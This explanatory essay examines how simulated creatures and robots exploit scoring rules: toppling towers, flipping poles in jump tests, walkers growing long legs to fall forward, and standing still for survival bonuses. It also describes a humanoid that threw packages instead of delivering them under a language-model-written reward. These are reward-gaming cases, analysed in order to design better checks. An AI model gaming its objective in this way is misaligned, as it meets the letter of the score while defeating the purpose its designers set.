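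Scoring distance on a fixed energy budget also avoids dividing by zero. *Predicting the metabolic energy costs of bipedalism using evolutionary robotics* scored simulated human gaits by how far they could travel on a fixed amount of energy. The best gait used about 200 joules per meter, within 15 percent of the value measured in people. Under this rule, a creature that falls without using energy scores only the distance of the fall, but the budget has to be large enough for walking to beat falling. That walker would cover 10 meters on 2,000 joules but only 1 meter on 200, which would tie with a toppling 2-meter rod.

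### Making the creature walk first

Ignoring energy until the creature can walk is the surest way to keep an energy score from rewarding falls. Oku and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds candidate solutions, to tune the muscle signals of a two-legged macaque model with a fixed body. At first, the score counted only the distance the model covered before falling. Energy was added once the model walked more than 9 meters, or about 12 strides, which is farther than a fall could carry it. In the final gait, the model moved at about 1 meter per second and used close to the roughly 15 joules per kilogram per meter estimated from real macaques.

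In *Torque Curve Optimization of Ankle Push-Off in Walking Bipedal Robots*, a robot had to walk for the full 30 seconds before the program calculated its cost of transport. Otherwise, the program assigned it a value of 10, equivalent to using energy equal to ten times its weight multiplied by the distance travelled. Distance was a second goal, so a robot that fell early did badly on both.

*Towards the Targeted Environment-Specific Evolution of Robot Components* (2018) evolved only the shape of a six-legged robot's legs. The controller moved each leg through a set stride, with a commanded walking speed of 1 meter per second, and the program favored shapes that needed less torque. The robot could not save energy by resting or falling, but it also could not evolve a new way of moving.

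Fu and colleagues used a target speed to discourage resting. They trained a four-legged robot with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller through repeated trials to increase a reward. Apart from penalties for drifting sideways and turning, the reward at each step was

20v* − 20|v − v*| − 0.04P,

where v* is the target speed, v is the actual forward speed and P is the power used by the motors. A robot that stands still gets exactly zero. One that walks at a target of 0.375 meters per second gets 7.5 minus the energy penalty, so walking pays as long as it takes less than about 187 watts. The robot first learned to stand still and later began to walk.

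Falling scored poorly because moving faster than the target lowered the reward and because a trial ended if the body pitched by more than about 11 degrees. The energy penalty also kept the robot from tapping its feet rapidly, a gait that would not have worked on real hardware. With the penalty, the walking robot used 65 percent less energy per meter than a standard controller that followed a preset stepping pattern.

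Low energy use doesn't guarantee a realistic gait, even when the creature can't fall. Sellers and Hirasaki (2018), in *Quadrupedal locomotor simulation*, report that minimizing energy per distance can produce extremely unrealistic movement in detailed models of animals. When they also required their simulated chimpanzee to be stable from side to side, its gait became more realistic but used more energy.

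Song and colleagues calculated their soft robots' energy use per unit of reward only for analysis, not for selection, so no robot could gain offspring by exploiting the measure. Bodies that learned well also tended to use less energy per unit of reward.

Adding thresholds and target speeds to the score specifies more of how a creature should move. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, found that much of the field's work relied on hand-written functions that more or less defined how to do the task. Oku and colleagues' full function, for example, also penalized joint angles that differed from those of a real macaque, but a newly evolved body has no real animal to copy.

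## How did creatures pass jumping tests without jumping?

Measuring how high a creature gets is an unreliable way to score jumping, though it seems easier than scoring walking. A body has some height before it moves, and one of its parts can rise while its center of mass sinks. Peter Krčah ran into both problems, one after the other, while evolving virtual creatures at Charles University in Prague. Lehman and colleagues give a first-hand account, since Krčah is a co-author, but they don't report how many runs produced each trick.

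### Towers that stood still

Krčah first scored each creature by the highest point its center of gravity reached during the trial. This measure produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters off the ground. Occasionally it produced a tall, static tower, which scored well because its center of gravity was high from the start.

A fairly short tower can win this test. If the jumper's mass is evenly spread, its center of gravity starts at 7.5 centimeters and peaks at 14.5 centimeters. A uniform tower scores half its height, so it ties with the jumper at 29 centimeters. A tower with nearly all its mass at the top only needs to be about as tall as the jumper, or 15 centimeters.

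Growing also helps a tower more than a jumper. Under Sims's limit on effector strength, a body that doubles in every dimension is eight times as heavy but only four times as strong. Its effectors push through twice the distance, so it jumps as high as before, but its center of gravity starts twice as high. A settling period would not have stopped towers with broad bases.

This loophole could also distort comparisons between breeding methods. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) compared methods on four tasks, including jumping. A run succeeded if a creature reached a preset winning score within 30,000 trials. Krčah's slides don't give the formula for scoring jumps. If he used the height of the center of gravity, a tall enough tower would have counted as a success, and a method that was good at growing towers would have seemed good at evolving jumpers.

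Krčah's own method may have limited the number of towers. It grouped similar robots into species, whose members had to share their fitness. If ten similar towers each scored 50, for example, each might count as only 5, and a lone jumper with 14.5 would beat them. But the method also started with very simple bodies and added parts gradually, as his thesis, *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), explains. A tower needs only one or two long blocks, so it could appear early.

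### Poles that flipped over

To exclude the towers, Krčah had the program pick the block closest to the ground at the start and score the greatest height that block reached. A static tower scores nothing under this rule because its bottom block stays on the floor. A column that only topples, as the early walkers did, also scores nothing.

Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times higher. If the comparison was with the earlier 7-centimeter jumps, the block used for scoring was getting about 70 centimeters off the ground. When Krčah watched the creatures, he found that they weren't jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long, thin pole. At the start of the trial, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung into the air. The score was the foot's height, because the foot was the block that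 had started lowest.

A simplified body shows how cheap this trick is. Take a small, heavy head on a light pole of length ℓ. After the kick, the head falls freely while the pole turns around it at ω radians per second. After t seconds, the height of the foot is

ℓ − ½gt² − ℓ cos(ωt).

With a 1-meter pole, the head lands after 0.45 seconds. If the pole makes half a turn in that time, the foot is 1 meter up when the head lands, and it peaks at 1.17 meters just before. The foot has to move at about 7 meters per second relative to the head, but the kick only has to speed up the pole. If the pole weighs 100 grams, this takes about 0.8 joules, while a 10-kilogram body needs 98 joules to jump 1 meter.

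At half that speed, the foot rises only about 6 centimeters, slightly less than Krčah's real jumpers managed. Selection could therefore favor a faster kick step by step. It could also favor a longer pole, because doubling the pole's length doubles the height the foot can reach but requires the foot to move only 41 percent faster.

### Lowest at the start or lowest now

Sims had also scored jumping in 1994 by the maximum height of a creature's lowest part. That phrase can describe two different programs. Krčah's program chose the lowest block once, before the creature moved. The more natural reading of Sims's rule is that the program finds the lowest part again at every time step. If zᵢ(t) is the height of part i at time t, and b is the part that started lowest, the two scores are

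Krčah: the maximum over t of z_b(t)

Sims: the maximum over t of the smallest zᵢ(t).

These rules can score the same movement differently. Suppose a 1-meter pole topples and then swings up over its tip until it stands upside down, with one end always on the floor. Krčah's rule gives it 1 meter, because the end it started on is now 1 meter high. Sims's rule gives it zero, because its lowest part stayed on the floor. If the pole instead hops 7 centimeters without turning, both rules give it 7 centimeters. Sims's score can't exceed Krčah's, because the lowest part is never higher than the part Krčah's program follows.

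Sims's rule still has a loophole, because a tall creature can get its lowest part off the floor by pulling up its feet. In the example with the heavy head, the pole is horizontal after a quarter turn, with head and foot both 75 centimeters above the floor. The creature scores 75 centimeters even though its center of mass has dropped by 25. A slower flip would score much less. There is no record of a creature using this trick in Sims's experiments. He reported some simple jumpers, but they varied less than his walkers and swimmers.

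### Other measures, tested on four bodies

The table gives scores in centimeters for four bodies in a ten-second trial. The tower is uniform, 1 meter tall and motionless. The flipping pole is the 1-meter pole with the fast kick. The crouching body starts folded, with its center of mass at 10 centimeters, then stands up, raising its center of mass to 50 centimeters without lifting its foot. The jumper is 15 centimeters tall and makes one 7-centimeter jump without changing its posture in the air.

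| Measure | Tower | Flipping pole | Crouching body | Jumper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest center of mass | 50 | 100 | 50 | 14.5 |
| Highest center of mass minus its starting height | 0 | 0 | 40 | 7 |
| Highest center of mass minus its lowest height | 0 | 100 | 40 | 7 |
| Highest position of the part that started lowest | 0 | 117 | 0 | 7 |
| Highest position of the part that is lowest now | 0 | 75 | 0 | 7 |
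| Average height of the part that is lowest now | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Highest center of mass minus its starting height, counted only off the ground | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Subtracting the starting height deals with the tower and the flipping pole, but it rewards the crouching body for standing up. A program can also subtract the wrong height. In the source code of Springbots, a program that evolves two-dimensional creatures, a comment describes the jumping score as the greatest height of the center of mass compared with its initial height. But the code returns the difference between the highest and lowest positions during the trial, so a creature can score by falling. A uniform 1-meter tower that toppled would get almost 50 centimeters, seven times the jumper's score. The file contains no results, so it is unknown whether any creature evolved to score this way.

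Sims's alternative to the maximum was the average height of the lowest part over the whole trial. This favors creatures that keep jumping, because a single 7-centimeter jump lasts about a quarter of a second and adds only about a millimeter to a ten-second average. Fifteen such jumps would just beat one fast flip. Averaging the height of the center of mass would instead favor the tower, which would score 50 centimeters, compared with 7.6 for the jumper.

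Requiring the creature to leave the ground excludes the crouching body, so only the jumper scores in the last row of the table. With a small change, the crouching body could pass this test too, by standing up and then pulling its foot off the floor. It would then be off the ground with its center of mass still nearly 40 centimeters above the starting height.

The program can prevent this by subtracting the height of the center of mass at the moment the creature leaves the ground. In the air, only gravity acts on the body as a whole, so no kick or tuck can change the path of the center of mass. If it is moving upward at speed v when the last part leaves the floor, it rises by

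v² / (2g).

The jumper takes off at 1.17 meters per second and rises 7 centimeters. The body that stands up and pulls in its foot scores zero, because its center of mass is not moving upward when the foot leaves the floor.

Even with this measure, a bounce can score higher than a jump. A heavy head that drops 1 meter and rebounds at 30 percent of its landing speed rises 9 centimeters, higher than the jumper does. Letting the body settle first prevents such bounces only for bodies that fall without help.

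A scoring rule based on height can't correct a simulator error that throws creatures into the air. Lehman and colleagues report that some of Sims's jumpers triggered an error in the collision code by touching the corners of two of their body parts together. The error launched them upward with unrealistic force. Their whole bodies did rise in the simulation, so Sims had to fix the code.

### Rewards for being tall

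A tower is a failure only if the researcher wants a jump. In *Comparison of different genotype encodings for simulated 3D agents*, Komosinski and Rotaru-Varga (2001) used Framsticks and treated passive height, active height and speed as separate tasks, and a motionless tower is a good solution for passive height.

A Framsticks course exercise, *Project 2*, likewise lists "tall" and "jumping" as different goals, which students could combine. If a combined score added body height and jump height, a creature could make up for not jumping by growing taller. Students must do ten runs per setting and plot the scores, then separately describe how the best creatures behave and whether this matches expectations.

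Height can also be a secondary goal for walkers. *Emergent Morphology* added a reward proportional to the average height of the head over the trial, where the head was the point at which the first body segment began. Standing still with a high head would earn this reward, but the creatures also had to travel to score well. Suppose each meter of average head height adds as much to the score as w meters of travel. A walker whose head averages 0.5 meters high then has to travel more than 1.5w meters to outscore a motionless tower with its head at 2 meters. That distance is 1.5 meters at w = 1 and 15 meters at w = 10.

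The results did include upright creatures that moved. *Emergent Morphology* describes some vaguely human forms that ambled awkwardly, propped up by a large tail like a kangaroo's. They needed the tail because they had no senses and couldn't correct their balance, which made walking on two legs for long nearly impossible. In another population with the same kind of reward, the creatures looked like six-legged horses and moved sideways like crabs. Both populations were rewarded for a high head, and these bodies achieved that while still being able to move around.

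The weights needed several rounds of adjustment. When the penalty for moving the head was too high, whole populations stopped moving, because a creature can't travel without moving its head at least a little.

Springbots has two height goals of its own, and both have loopholes. One, called "equilibrium", divides the height of the center of mass by the current height of the body and averages the result over the trial. A uniform rod scores one-half whether it is standing, leaning or lying flat, so falling over doesn't lower its score. The code gives zero to bodies whose average height is below a small threshold, but this excludes only the flattest. A top-heavy pole scores higher standing up, close to 1.

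The other goal averages the ratio of height to width over 400 time steps. A column 1 meter tall and 1 millimeter wide has a ratio of 1,000, so standing upright for a single time step adds 2.5 to its average. A body 2.5 times as tall as it is wide would have to stand for the entire trial to earn the same score.

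## Do learning algorithms and AI designers find the same tricks?

Falling also turns up when researchers keep a similar measurement but search with reinforcement learning, which suggests that it isn't a quirk of evolutionary search. However, a learner that can't change its body has less to gain from falling. Systems in which language models write the reward or propose the body offer another test of whether falling depends on the search method.

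### A walker with very long legs

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of loopholes, includes a learning agent that grew extremely long legs, fell forward and reached the goal. The example comes from David Ha, who let simulated robots change parts of their bodies while they learned to move (*Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, 2018). One was a two-legged walker that had to cross slightly uneven ground within a time limit without falling over.

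The walker's head, joints and materials were fixed, and it could change only the length and width of its four leg parts, each to between 25 and 175 percent of the original. Within those limits, Ha describes no walker that scored by falling. Over ten runs, walkers with adjustable legs averaged 354 points, compared with 345 for the original body. On a harder course with obstacles and pits, they averaged 326, compared with 300 for the original. Longer legs helped with real movement. In one run, the walker stretched one leg to about one and a half times its original length and hopped along on both legs as if on springs.

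When Ha removed the limits, the walker usually grew longer rear legs early in training, which let it tumble farther along the course for a higher reward. In another version, it became extremely tall, fell over and landed near the exit. The outtakes that accompany the paper show these walkers but don't give their heights or scores.

In the limited runs, Ha multiplied each original length by

1 + 0.75 tanh(w),

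where w is a number that the search adjusts. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, no part can grow beyond 1.75 times its original length. For the tall walker, Ha used exp(w) instead, which has no upper limit. At w = 3, a leg is 20 times its original length, and each further increase of 0.7 doubles it. Legs about as long as the course are enough to reach the exit in a single fall.

Ha's search method is closely related to evolution, which makes this example a weaker test of whether learning algorithms find the same tricks. The method drew 192 combinations of body and controller at random from a probability distribution, ran each one 16 times, and shifted the distribution toward those with the highest average rewards. Ha notes the link to evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary algorithms. The example shows that the trick doesn't depend on Sims's way of breeding creatures, but it doesn't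 show that a method that learns from every step of a trial would find it.

Ha also tried rewarding small legs, by multiplying the reward by

1 + log(original leg area / new leg area).

The walker's leg area shrank to 8 percent of the original, and it still averaged 323 points before the multiplier. A multiplier based on area would be a poor substitute for a length limit, because a leg that is four times as long and a quarter as wide has the same area and earns the same multiplier.

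### Diving with a fixed body

Most reinforcement learning research uses a body with a fixed design, but that body can still throw itself forward. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists a simulated musculoskeletal model that learned hopping, jumping and diving gaits to increase its reward for running.

In a more informative experiment, reported in *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged walker with a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5, a fixed reward for every time step in which it had not fallen. They ran each setting ten times and left the bonus out of the scores when comparing results. With no bonus, the walker got stuck falling forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never took a step. The default value of 1 gave by far the best results.

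The table uses four invented behaviors to show how the bonus changes the incentives. In each case, the walker earns its forward speed in meters per second plus the bonus at every step, and a fall ends the trial.

| Behavior | No bonus | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunges at 1.5 m/s for 30 steps, then falls | 45 | 75 | 195 |
| Stands still for 1,000 steps | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Walks at 1 m/s for 200 steps, then falls | 200 | 400 | 1,200 |
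| Walks at 1 m/s for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

Steady walking scores highest in every column, so the difficulty is learning to do it. Without a bonus, a lunge scores more than standing still, and a beginner can't yet walk 200 steps. With a bonus of 5, a walker that has learned to stand loses most of its score if it tries to walk and falls, and even perfect walking would score only a fifth more than standing. A bonus of 1 leaves some of this problem, but walking then earns twice as much as standing.

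Discounting makes an early lunge even more attractive. Many learning methods count later rewards for less, and Reda and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 per step. At 60 steps per second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 0.2 percent of an immediate one. Sims, by contrast, gave extra weight to his swimmers' movement late in the trial. In the no-bonus column, a steady walker ties with the lunge at 0.045 meters per second if all steps count equally. With discounting, it needs about 0.39 meters per second, nearly nine times as much. Reda and colleagues explain the dives by saying that a basic gait is too hard to discover without a bonus, and don't attribute them to discounting.

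Leaving out the bonus doesn't always produce dives. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* used no bonus, and its robots averaged more than 2 meters per second under its most lenient fall cutoff. They had between 5 and 15 powered joints and used a different learning algorithm, either of which could explain the difference.

### Standing still for the bonus

Designers often discourage falling with a survival bonus, which rewards a simulated robot for staying upright. The main side effect is that the robot can learn to stand still. In Gym, a collection of standard training tasks, a one-legged hopper gets 1 point per time step for staying up, on top of its reward for moving forward. The humanoid gets 5 points per time step, so standing through a 1,000-step trial earns it 5,000 points.

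*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) reports humanoids that did this. The search method made random changes to the controller and followed those that raised the reward. The paper attributes the behavior to the bonus, which discourages controllers that fall early, although a search has to pass through such controllers before it finds one that walks.

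*Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) reports the same problem with an evolutionary method and subtracts the 5 points from every step during training. This removes the reason to stand still, but it recreates the setting in which Reda and colleagues' walker dived.

Reda and colleagues found that walkers got stuck more easily when the controller chose target angles for the joints instead of forces. A constant set of angles can hold a standing pose, so the walker could collect the bonus without learning any timing. They avoided this by starting the early trials from more varied poses, then returning to the normal start once the walker had a basic gait.

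Some researchers make the bonus negative after a fall. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), a humanoid gets 5 points per step while its body is at a height of at least 1.0, and loses 5 per step below that. It therefore scores 10 points less for each step it stays down than for each step it stays up, but standing still earns as much as it would without the penalty.

Multiplying the terms of a reward deals with both problems. For its stair-climbing task, *HumanoidBench* (2024) multiplies a term for forward speed by a term for an upright torso, so a robot scores badly if it stands still or slides along on its stomach. The torso can lean by up to 60 degrees before the upright term starts to drop, but a further requirement on head height does much to keep the robot upright. The head has to be 1.2 meters above the feet for the full reward, and most of the value is gone if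 it is 45 centimeters lower. The drawback of multiplication is that a robot early in training gets little credit for managing only one of the two.

### Ending the trial at a fall

The other common guard is a cutoff. After each time step, the program checks the torso's height and sometimes its tilt. If either is outside the allowed range, the program ends the trial and returns the robot to its starting pose. Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, applies this cutoff to the hopper by default and otherwise ends the trial after 1,000 steps. In MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper*, the torso must stay above a height of 0.7 and within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of vertical.

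A dive still scores something under either a tilt limit or a height limit, but a tilt limit stops it much sooner. When a rigid rod has tilted by 11 degrees, its center of mass has covered only 20 percent of the distance it would cover in a full fall. A cutoff at half the starting height, as calculated earlier, allows 87 percent.

Researchers also end trials early to make learning easier. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a robot that walks well for ten seconds, then falls and thrashes on the ground for the rest of the trial. The penalties for thrashing make the earlier steps look worse than they were. If the trial ends at the fall, the learning algorithm can credit those steps properly. *Learning Humanoid Robot Running Skills through Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) reports that its robot could not get up, so anything recorded after a fall was useless for training.

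That experiment also shows how ending a trial early can interfere with a reward for speed. At each step, the humanoid's reward was the distance it moved, and in the first version the trial ended at a finish line 28 meters away. A faster runner finished sooner and so had less time to collect reward. The second version removed the finish line and ended each trial after 400 steps, or earlier if the humanoid fell.

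A cutoff can keep a search from finding ways of moving that work. Dharna and colleagues describe researchers removing the cutoff for a humanoid and searching for as many different gaits as possible. The humanoid immediately fell over, then pushed itself along on its hips with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. It kept moving under its own power, so it had not scored by falling, though it wasn't walking either.

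### Cutoffs that misfire

To measure how much the choice of cutoff matters, *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* trained controllers for its 100 evolved robots under three rules: a cutoff at 20 percent of the torso's starting height, a cutoff at 50 percent, and no cutoff. It did three training runs for each robot under each rule and scored the resulting 900 controllers in the same way.

The rankings under the 50 percent rule and with no cutoff had a correlation of only 0.21. Random differences between runs alone would have lowered the correlation to about 0.89. The two top-20 lists shared ten bodies, while two lists made under the same rule would be expected to share about 16.

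Some cutoffs didn't work as intended. Each torso was a sphere with a radius of 10 centimeters, so its center could not get lower than 10 centimeters on flat ground. For the 28 shortest robots, the 20 percent cutoff was below that height, so it never registered a fall. The 50 percent cutoff was too high for 11 robots. Every trial began with a short drop, and theirs typically ended within 0.4 seconds.

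The earlier project that evolved these bodies had a similar gap in its fall check. It set the cutoff by subtracting 20 centimeters from the starting height and halving the result. For the 25 robots that started at 30 centimeters, the cutoff was 5 centimeters, too low to detect a torso lying on the floor. Gymnasium's four-legged "ant" has the same problem, because its limit of 20 centimeters is less than its torso's radius of 25 centimeters.

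Bodies that had evolved on flat ground lost the most without a cutoff. Their reward per step was 45 percent lower than under the 20 percent rule, compared with 16 percent lower for bodies evolved on rough terrain. One explanation in the paper is that robots on flat ground rarely had to recover from awkward positions as they evolved.

Reward per step could favor robots that lunge and fall within a second, because it leaves out the time after a trial ends. To check, the researchers also divided the total reward by the full length of the trial, so that a robot earned nothing for the time after a fall. The difference between the groups of bodies remained, so short lunges are unlikely to explain it. The researchers recommend testing the best bodies under several cutoffs. Bodies chosen by their worst result across the three rules earned at least 91 percent as much reward under each rule as the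 bodies that scored best under that rule.

### When language models write the reward

Language models have read about many of these guards, and they use them. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), a model-written reward trains a four-legged robot to recover from pushes. It includes a survival bonus of 0.3, a penalty of 20 for falling, and three terms for staying upright. With u as the uprightness of the body, from 1 when upright to 0 when lying on its side, these terms are

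4u + 10 max(0, u − 0.8)² − 20 max(0, 0.65 − u)².

An upright robot gets 4.4 per step from these reward terms, and one lying on its side loses 8.45. The reward also favors staying near the starting point. That suits a robot that has to stay in place, but in a walking task the same terms would encourage it to stand still.

Rewards written by language models have also produced loopholes. *RDA* (2026) compares two systems that use language models to write rewards, the earlier Eureka and the newer RDA. On four humanoid tasks, both outperformed human-written rewards, but with Eureka's rewards the humanoid threw packages instead of delivering them. RDA splits a task into parts, diagnoses failures and revises the reward, and its humanoids followed the instructions. Throwing a package, like falling instead of walking, gets something to the right place without the behavior the researcher wanted.

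In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), an AI agent proposed training rewards for a four-legged robot and a two-legged one, on flat and rough ground, with 72 candidate rewards per method. The program scored each trained controller by how closely it followed its commands and deducted points for falls, whatever reward the agent had chosen for training. The paper also plots the fall rate separately, so readers can see whether a better score came with more falls.

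Writing a reward this way still takes human work. *MAPL* (2026) notes that language models have limited ability to set the size of each reward term, and that rewards for complex robot tasks need repeated revision and substantial manual tuning. Its method instead trains a separate scoring model for each goal, using comparisons between pairs of movements.

### When AI designs the body

In *Debate2Create* (2025), language models debate the design of a robot's body and its reward. One design had a small torso and light lower legs. Before the simulation, the model responsible for control predicted that this body might bounce and pitch at speed unless the reward also covered uprightness and smooth effort. The design then scored 27,784. A panel of language models rated it fast but only marginally stable and likely to fall if disturbed. The panel based its assessment on the distance traveled and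 the design's dimensions, so the risk of falling was a prediction, not an observation.

Most reports of large-scale searches over bodies and controllers don't include this kind of criticism. *Beyond Task Reward* says that the search methods differ, but the result reported is always the reward earned by a body and its controller together. You can't tell from that number whether the pair walked or fell, so the lack of reported falls isn't evidence that none occurred.

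The limits on a body can at least show how much room there was for the trick. *Bridging Body and Brain* (2026) allows up to 29 parts in its crawling task, but no chain of limbs can branch more than four levels deep. These limits and those on each part's dimensions cap the body's height, much as Ha's 175 percent rule did. Another task allows up to 14 parts and rewards the root's forward velocity, so a falling or unfolding body could still gain some reward if its root moved forward.

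*Panini* screens bodies by their geometry before scoring them, and only 6.8 percent of 500 random designs passed. In a separate sample of 100 bodies, none caused a numerical failure in the simulator. A test for such failures can catch a body that flies apart, but it would miss one that topples, because toppling is physically correct.

Random noise has the same limitation. *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining* suggests adding noise so that robots can't rely on inaccuracies in the simulation. This can spoil a trick that depends on an exact sequence of simulator errors, but it won't stop a tall column from falling over.

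## How can a fall be told from locomotion?

Sims counted any way of moving on land as walking. He accepted a creature that rocked itself forward by wagging a limb in the air, but not a column that toppled. Both ended up in a new place and neither walked in the ordinary sense, so resemblance to walking can't explain the difference. Nor can falling, because people fall a little with every step.

### Walking as a repeated fall

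Researchers often model human walking as an upside-down pendulum, a mass on a stiff leg that pivots over the foot. *Human Locomotion in Hypogravity* describes the center of mass following an arc, slowing down as it rises and speeding up as it falls. In the second half of that arc, the body is starting to topple. Then the other foot lands and the body has to rise again, which *Plantar flexors are the main engine of walking in healthy adults* compares to a pole vault over the front leg. Right after landing, the center of mass is at its lowest and slowing down, so the walker has to lift it and speed it up again.

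A person walking at about 5.5 kilometers per hour saves around 65 percent of the work they would otherwise do on their center of mass by trading speed for height and back. Muscles do the rest of the work. *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking* uses a simplified model in which a push from the back leg replaces the energy lost when the front foot hits the ground, so each step can start at the same speed as the last.

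This suggests defining locomotion, for now, as movement that returns the body to an earlier posture, farther along and ready to repeat the movement. A fall doesn't qualify because it uses up the body's height and leaves it in a posture from which it can't fall again.

McGeer (1990), in *Passive Dynamic Walking*, expressed the idea of repetition mathematically. He built a two-legged machine with no motor that walked down shallow ramps. If αₖ is the angle of the legs at the start of step k, and Ωₖ stands for the speeds at which they are turning, a steady walk requires

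αₖ₊₁ = αₖ and Ωₖ₊₁ = Ωₖ.

These conditions don't include the machine's position on the ramp, so that position can change while everything else repeats. A toppled column can't meet the conditions without first standing back up.

McGeer's machine is hard to classify as falling or walking, because all its energy comes from losing height. On a 2.5 percent slope, it walked at 0.46 meters per second and dropped 2.5 centimeters for every meter it moved forward. But it dropped only because the ramp did, and it started each step at the same height above the ground under its feet. A toppling rod's center of mass drops one meter for each meter it moves forward, 40 times as much, and all of that drop brings it closer to the ground.

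On a flat floor, the same kind of machine would stop. McGeer explains this with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls from spoke to spoke. On level ground, each landing multiplies the wheel's speed by the same factor η, which is less than 1. If all the mass is at the hub, η is the cosine of the angle between neighboring spokes, so a ten-spoke wheel keeps 81 percent of its speed at each landing and less than half after four. Soon it is too slow to get over the next spoke. On a slope, the wheel can regain at each step the speed it lost in the landing. Whether a movement counts as locomotion therefore depends on the ground as well as the body, and a walking test is stricter on a flat floor than on a slope.

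A steady gait on flat ground needs a source of energy. According to *Minimally Actuated Walking*, an animal moving steadily must do mechanical work to replace the energy it loses. Sims's limb-wagging creature did this work with its effectors, and each rock of its body returned it to a position from which the next rock could begin.

### Rolling and tumbling

A body can turn upside down and still be moving under its own power. One of the creatures Sims evolved for his contests moved across the floor by tumbling repeatedly with two arm-like limbs. It passes the test because each tumble brings it back to an earlier posture.

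A single flip doesn't show whether a body can keep going. The 10-kilogram, 2-meter tower described earlier needs only half a joule to tip over. To stand on its other end, it then has to raise its center of mass by about 0.9 meters, which takes 89 joules. A tower with effectors strong enough to do this could travel end over end, and that would be locomotion. A cube can keep flipping more easily, because every flip needs the same lift, about a fifth of its side length.

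Posture alone can be misleading for a round body. Suppose a ball pushes off once with an arm and never pulls the arm back. The ball returns to the same orientation with every turn, but it gradually slows down. McGeer's conditions exclude this motion because they cover speed as well as angle. The arm also distinguishes the motion from locomotion, since the arm can't push again until it bends.

A test that looks for repeated postures should compare two moments during the movement. If it used the starting pose instead, it could reject a creature that starts upright, falls over and then crawls well for the rest of the trial. Gaits also vary from step to step, so a researcher has to decide how close two postures must be to count as the same. Jumping needs a looser rule, because a single good jump is a success even if the creature lands on its back.

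### Are these creatures cheating?

Sims called falling onto the cube an "inelegant strategy", and his website describes his reel of outtakes, "Virtual Creature Bloopers", as showing "unexpected methods of cheating". The word "cheating" fits Sims's aims, but a falling column had no information about those aims and did exactly what the fitness function rewarded.

Hayles argues that the designer's intentions are implicit in the fitness function and "become explicit" when he steps in to stop an inelegant solution. On this reading, the slanted plane in the cube contest enforced the designer's preference about how creatures should win rather than correcting a mistake in the physics. This is persuasive for falling, which would work on a real floor, but less so for simulator errors, which Sims had a reason to fix whatever behavior he preferred.

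Hayles first describes Sims's fix correctly, saying that taller creatures had to start farther back. Later she writes that he "put a limit on how tall the creatures can get", which doesn't match his account of the contest. A height limit would have ruled out tall bodies, but Sims's rule took away their head start and still let them use their height to reach.

Lehman and colleagues view the exploits more favorably, although they call Krčah's flipping poles a "cheat". They define creativity as producing something both original and effective, and argue that evolution in computers often meets this standard. They also consider the stories useful to other researchers, because an unacceptable solution can reveal a requirement that nobody had thought to write down. Sims's unwritten requirement was that the creature should not get its speed from its starting height.

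Their definition doesn't say what a solution has to be effective at. A toppling column is effective at raising average speed over ten seconds but useless for crossing a room. People who judge it by the formula can reasonably call it creative, and those who judge it by the purpose of the experiment can call it a failure, but both can agree that the formula needs changing.

Taylor and Massey worried about how much the fitness function would need changing, since writing detailed rules defeats the purpose of designing creatures automatically. But they considered their goal partly met, because simple fitness functions sometimes produced the movement they wanted. One compromise is to keep the simple function during evolution and apply stricter tests only to the winners. Researchers then don't have to anticipate every trick, but they may have to discard a whole run if its winner fails. If one run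 in five produced a real walker, getting one would take five runs on average.

### Checks on a winning creature

The table shows how six invented creatures would do in some of these tests. The column leans slightly at the start, and the tower tips itself over with a small flap. The unfolding body has five 1-meter blocks. The ball pushes off at 1.2 meters per second and slows by 0.05 meters per second every second, roughly as it would with the rolling friction McGeer estimated for his machine. The walker is a uniform body 1 meter tall that moves at 0.5 meters per second until it trips at second 12 and can't get up. For the table's last column, the program runs a new trial that starts with the creature at rest in the posture it had after 20 seconds.

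| Creature | First 10 seconds | First 10 seconds, effectors off | Next 10 seconds | New 10-second trial from its final posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-meter column | 1 m | 1 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 2-meter tower with a flap | 1.1 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Unfolding body | 2 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Ball with an arm | 9.5 m | 0 m | 4.5 m | 0 m |
| Walker that trips | 5 m | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 0 m |
| Steady crawler | 0.8 m | 0 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |

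One check is to measure the creature's passive score, which takes only one extra trial with the effectors off. This catches the column, which scores the same with or without them, but misses the tower, the unfolding body and the ball, which all need a push to start. The walker collapses and scores half a meter with its effectors off, only a tenth of its normal score, so a passive score above zero doesn't prove a trick. On a slope the check can fail completely, because McGeer's machine really does walk but gets its whole score passively.

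One test is to double the trial length and measure the distance covered in the extra time, which is more informative than the total. A creature that topples one meter and then crawls half a meter in the extra ten seconds has a crawling speed of 0.05 meters per second, whatever its first score was. This test detects the tower and the unfolding body, as well as a creature that evolved to fall just before the end of the normal trial, because that fall is over before the extra time begins.

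The ball does well here because it slows down gradually. The walker does worse than it should because selection never rewarded it for staying upright past 10 seconds. Tripping at 12 seconds is a serious fault in a robot that has to keep walking, but it doesn't mean the first 5 meters came from a fall.

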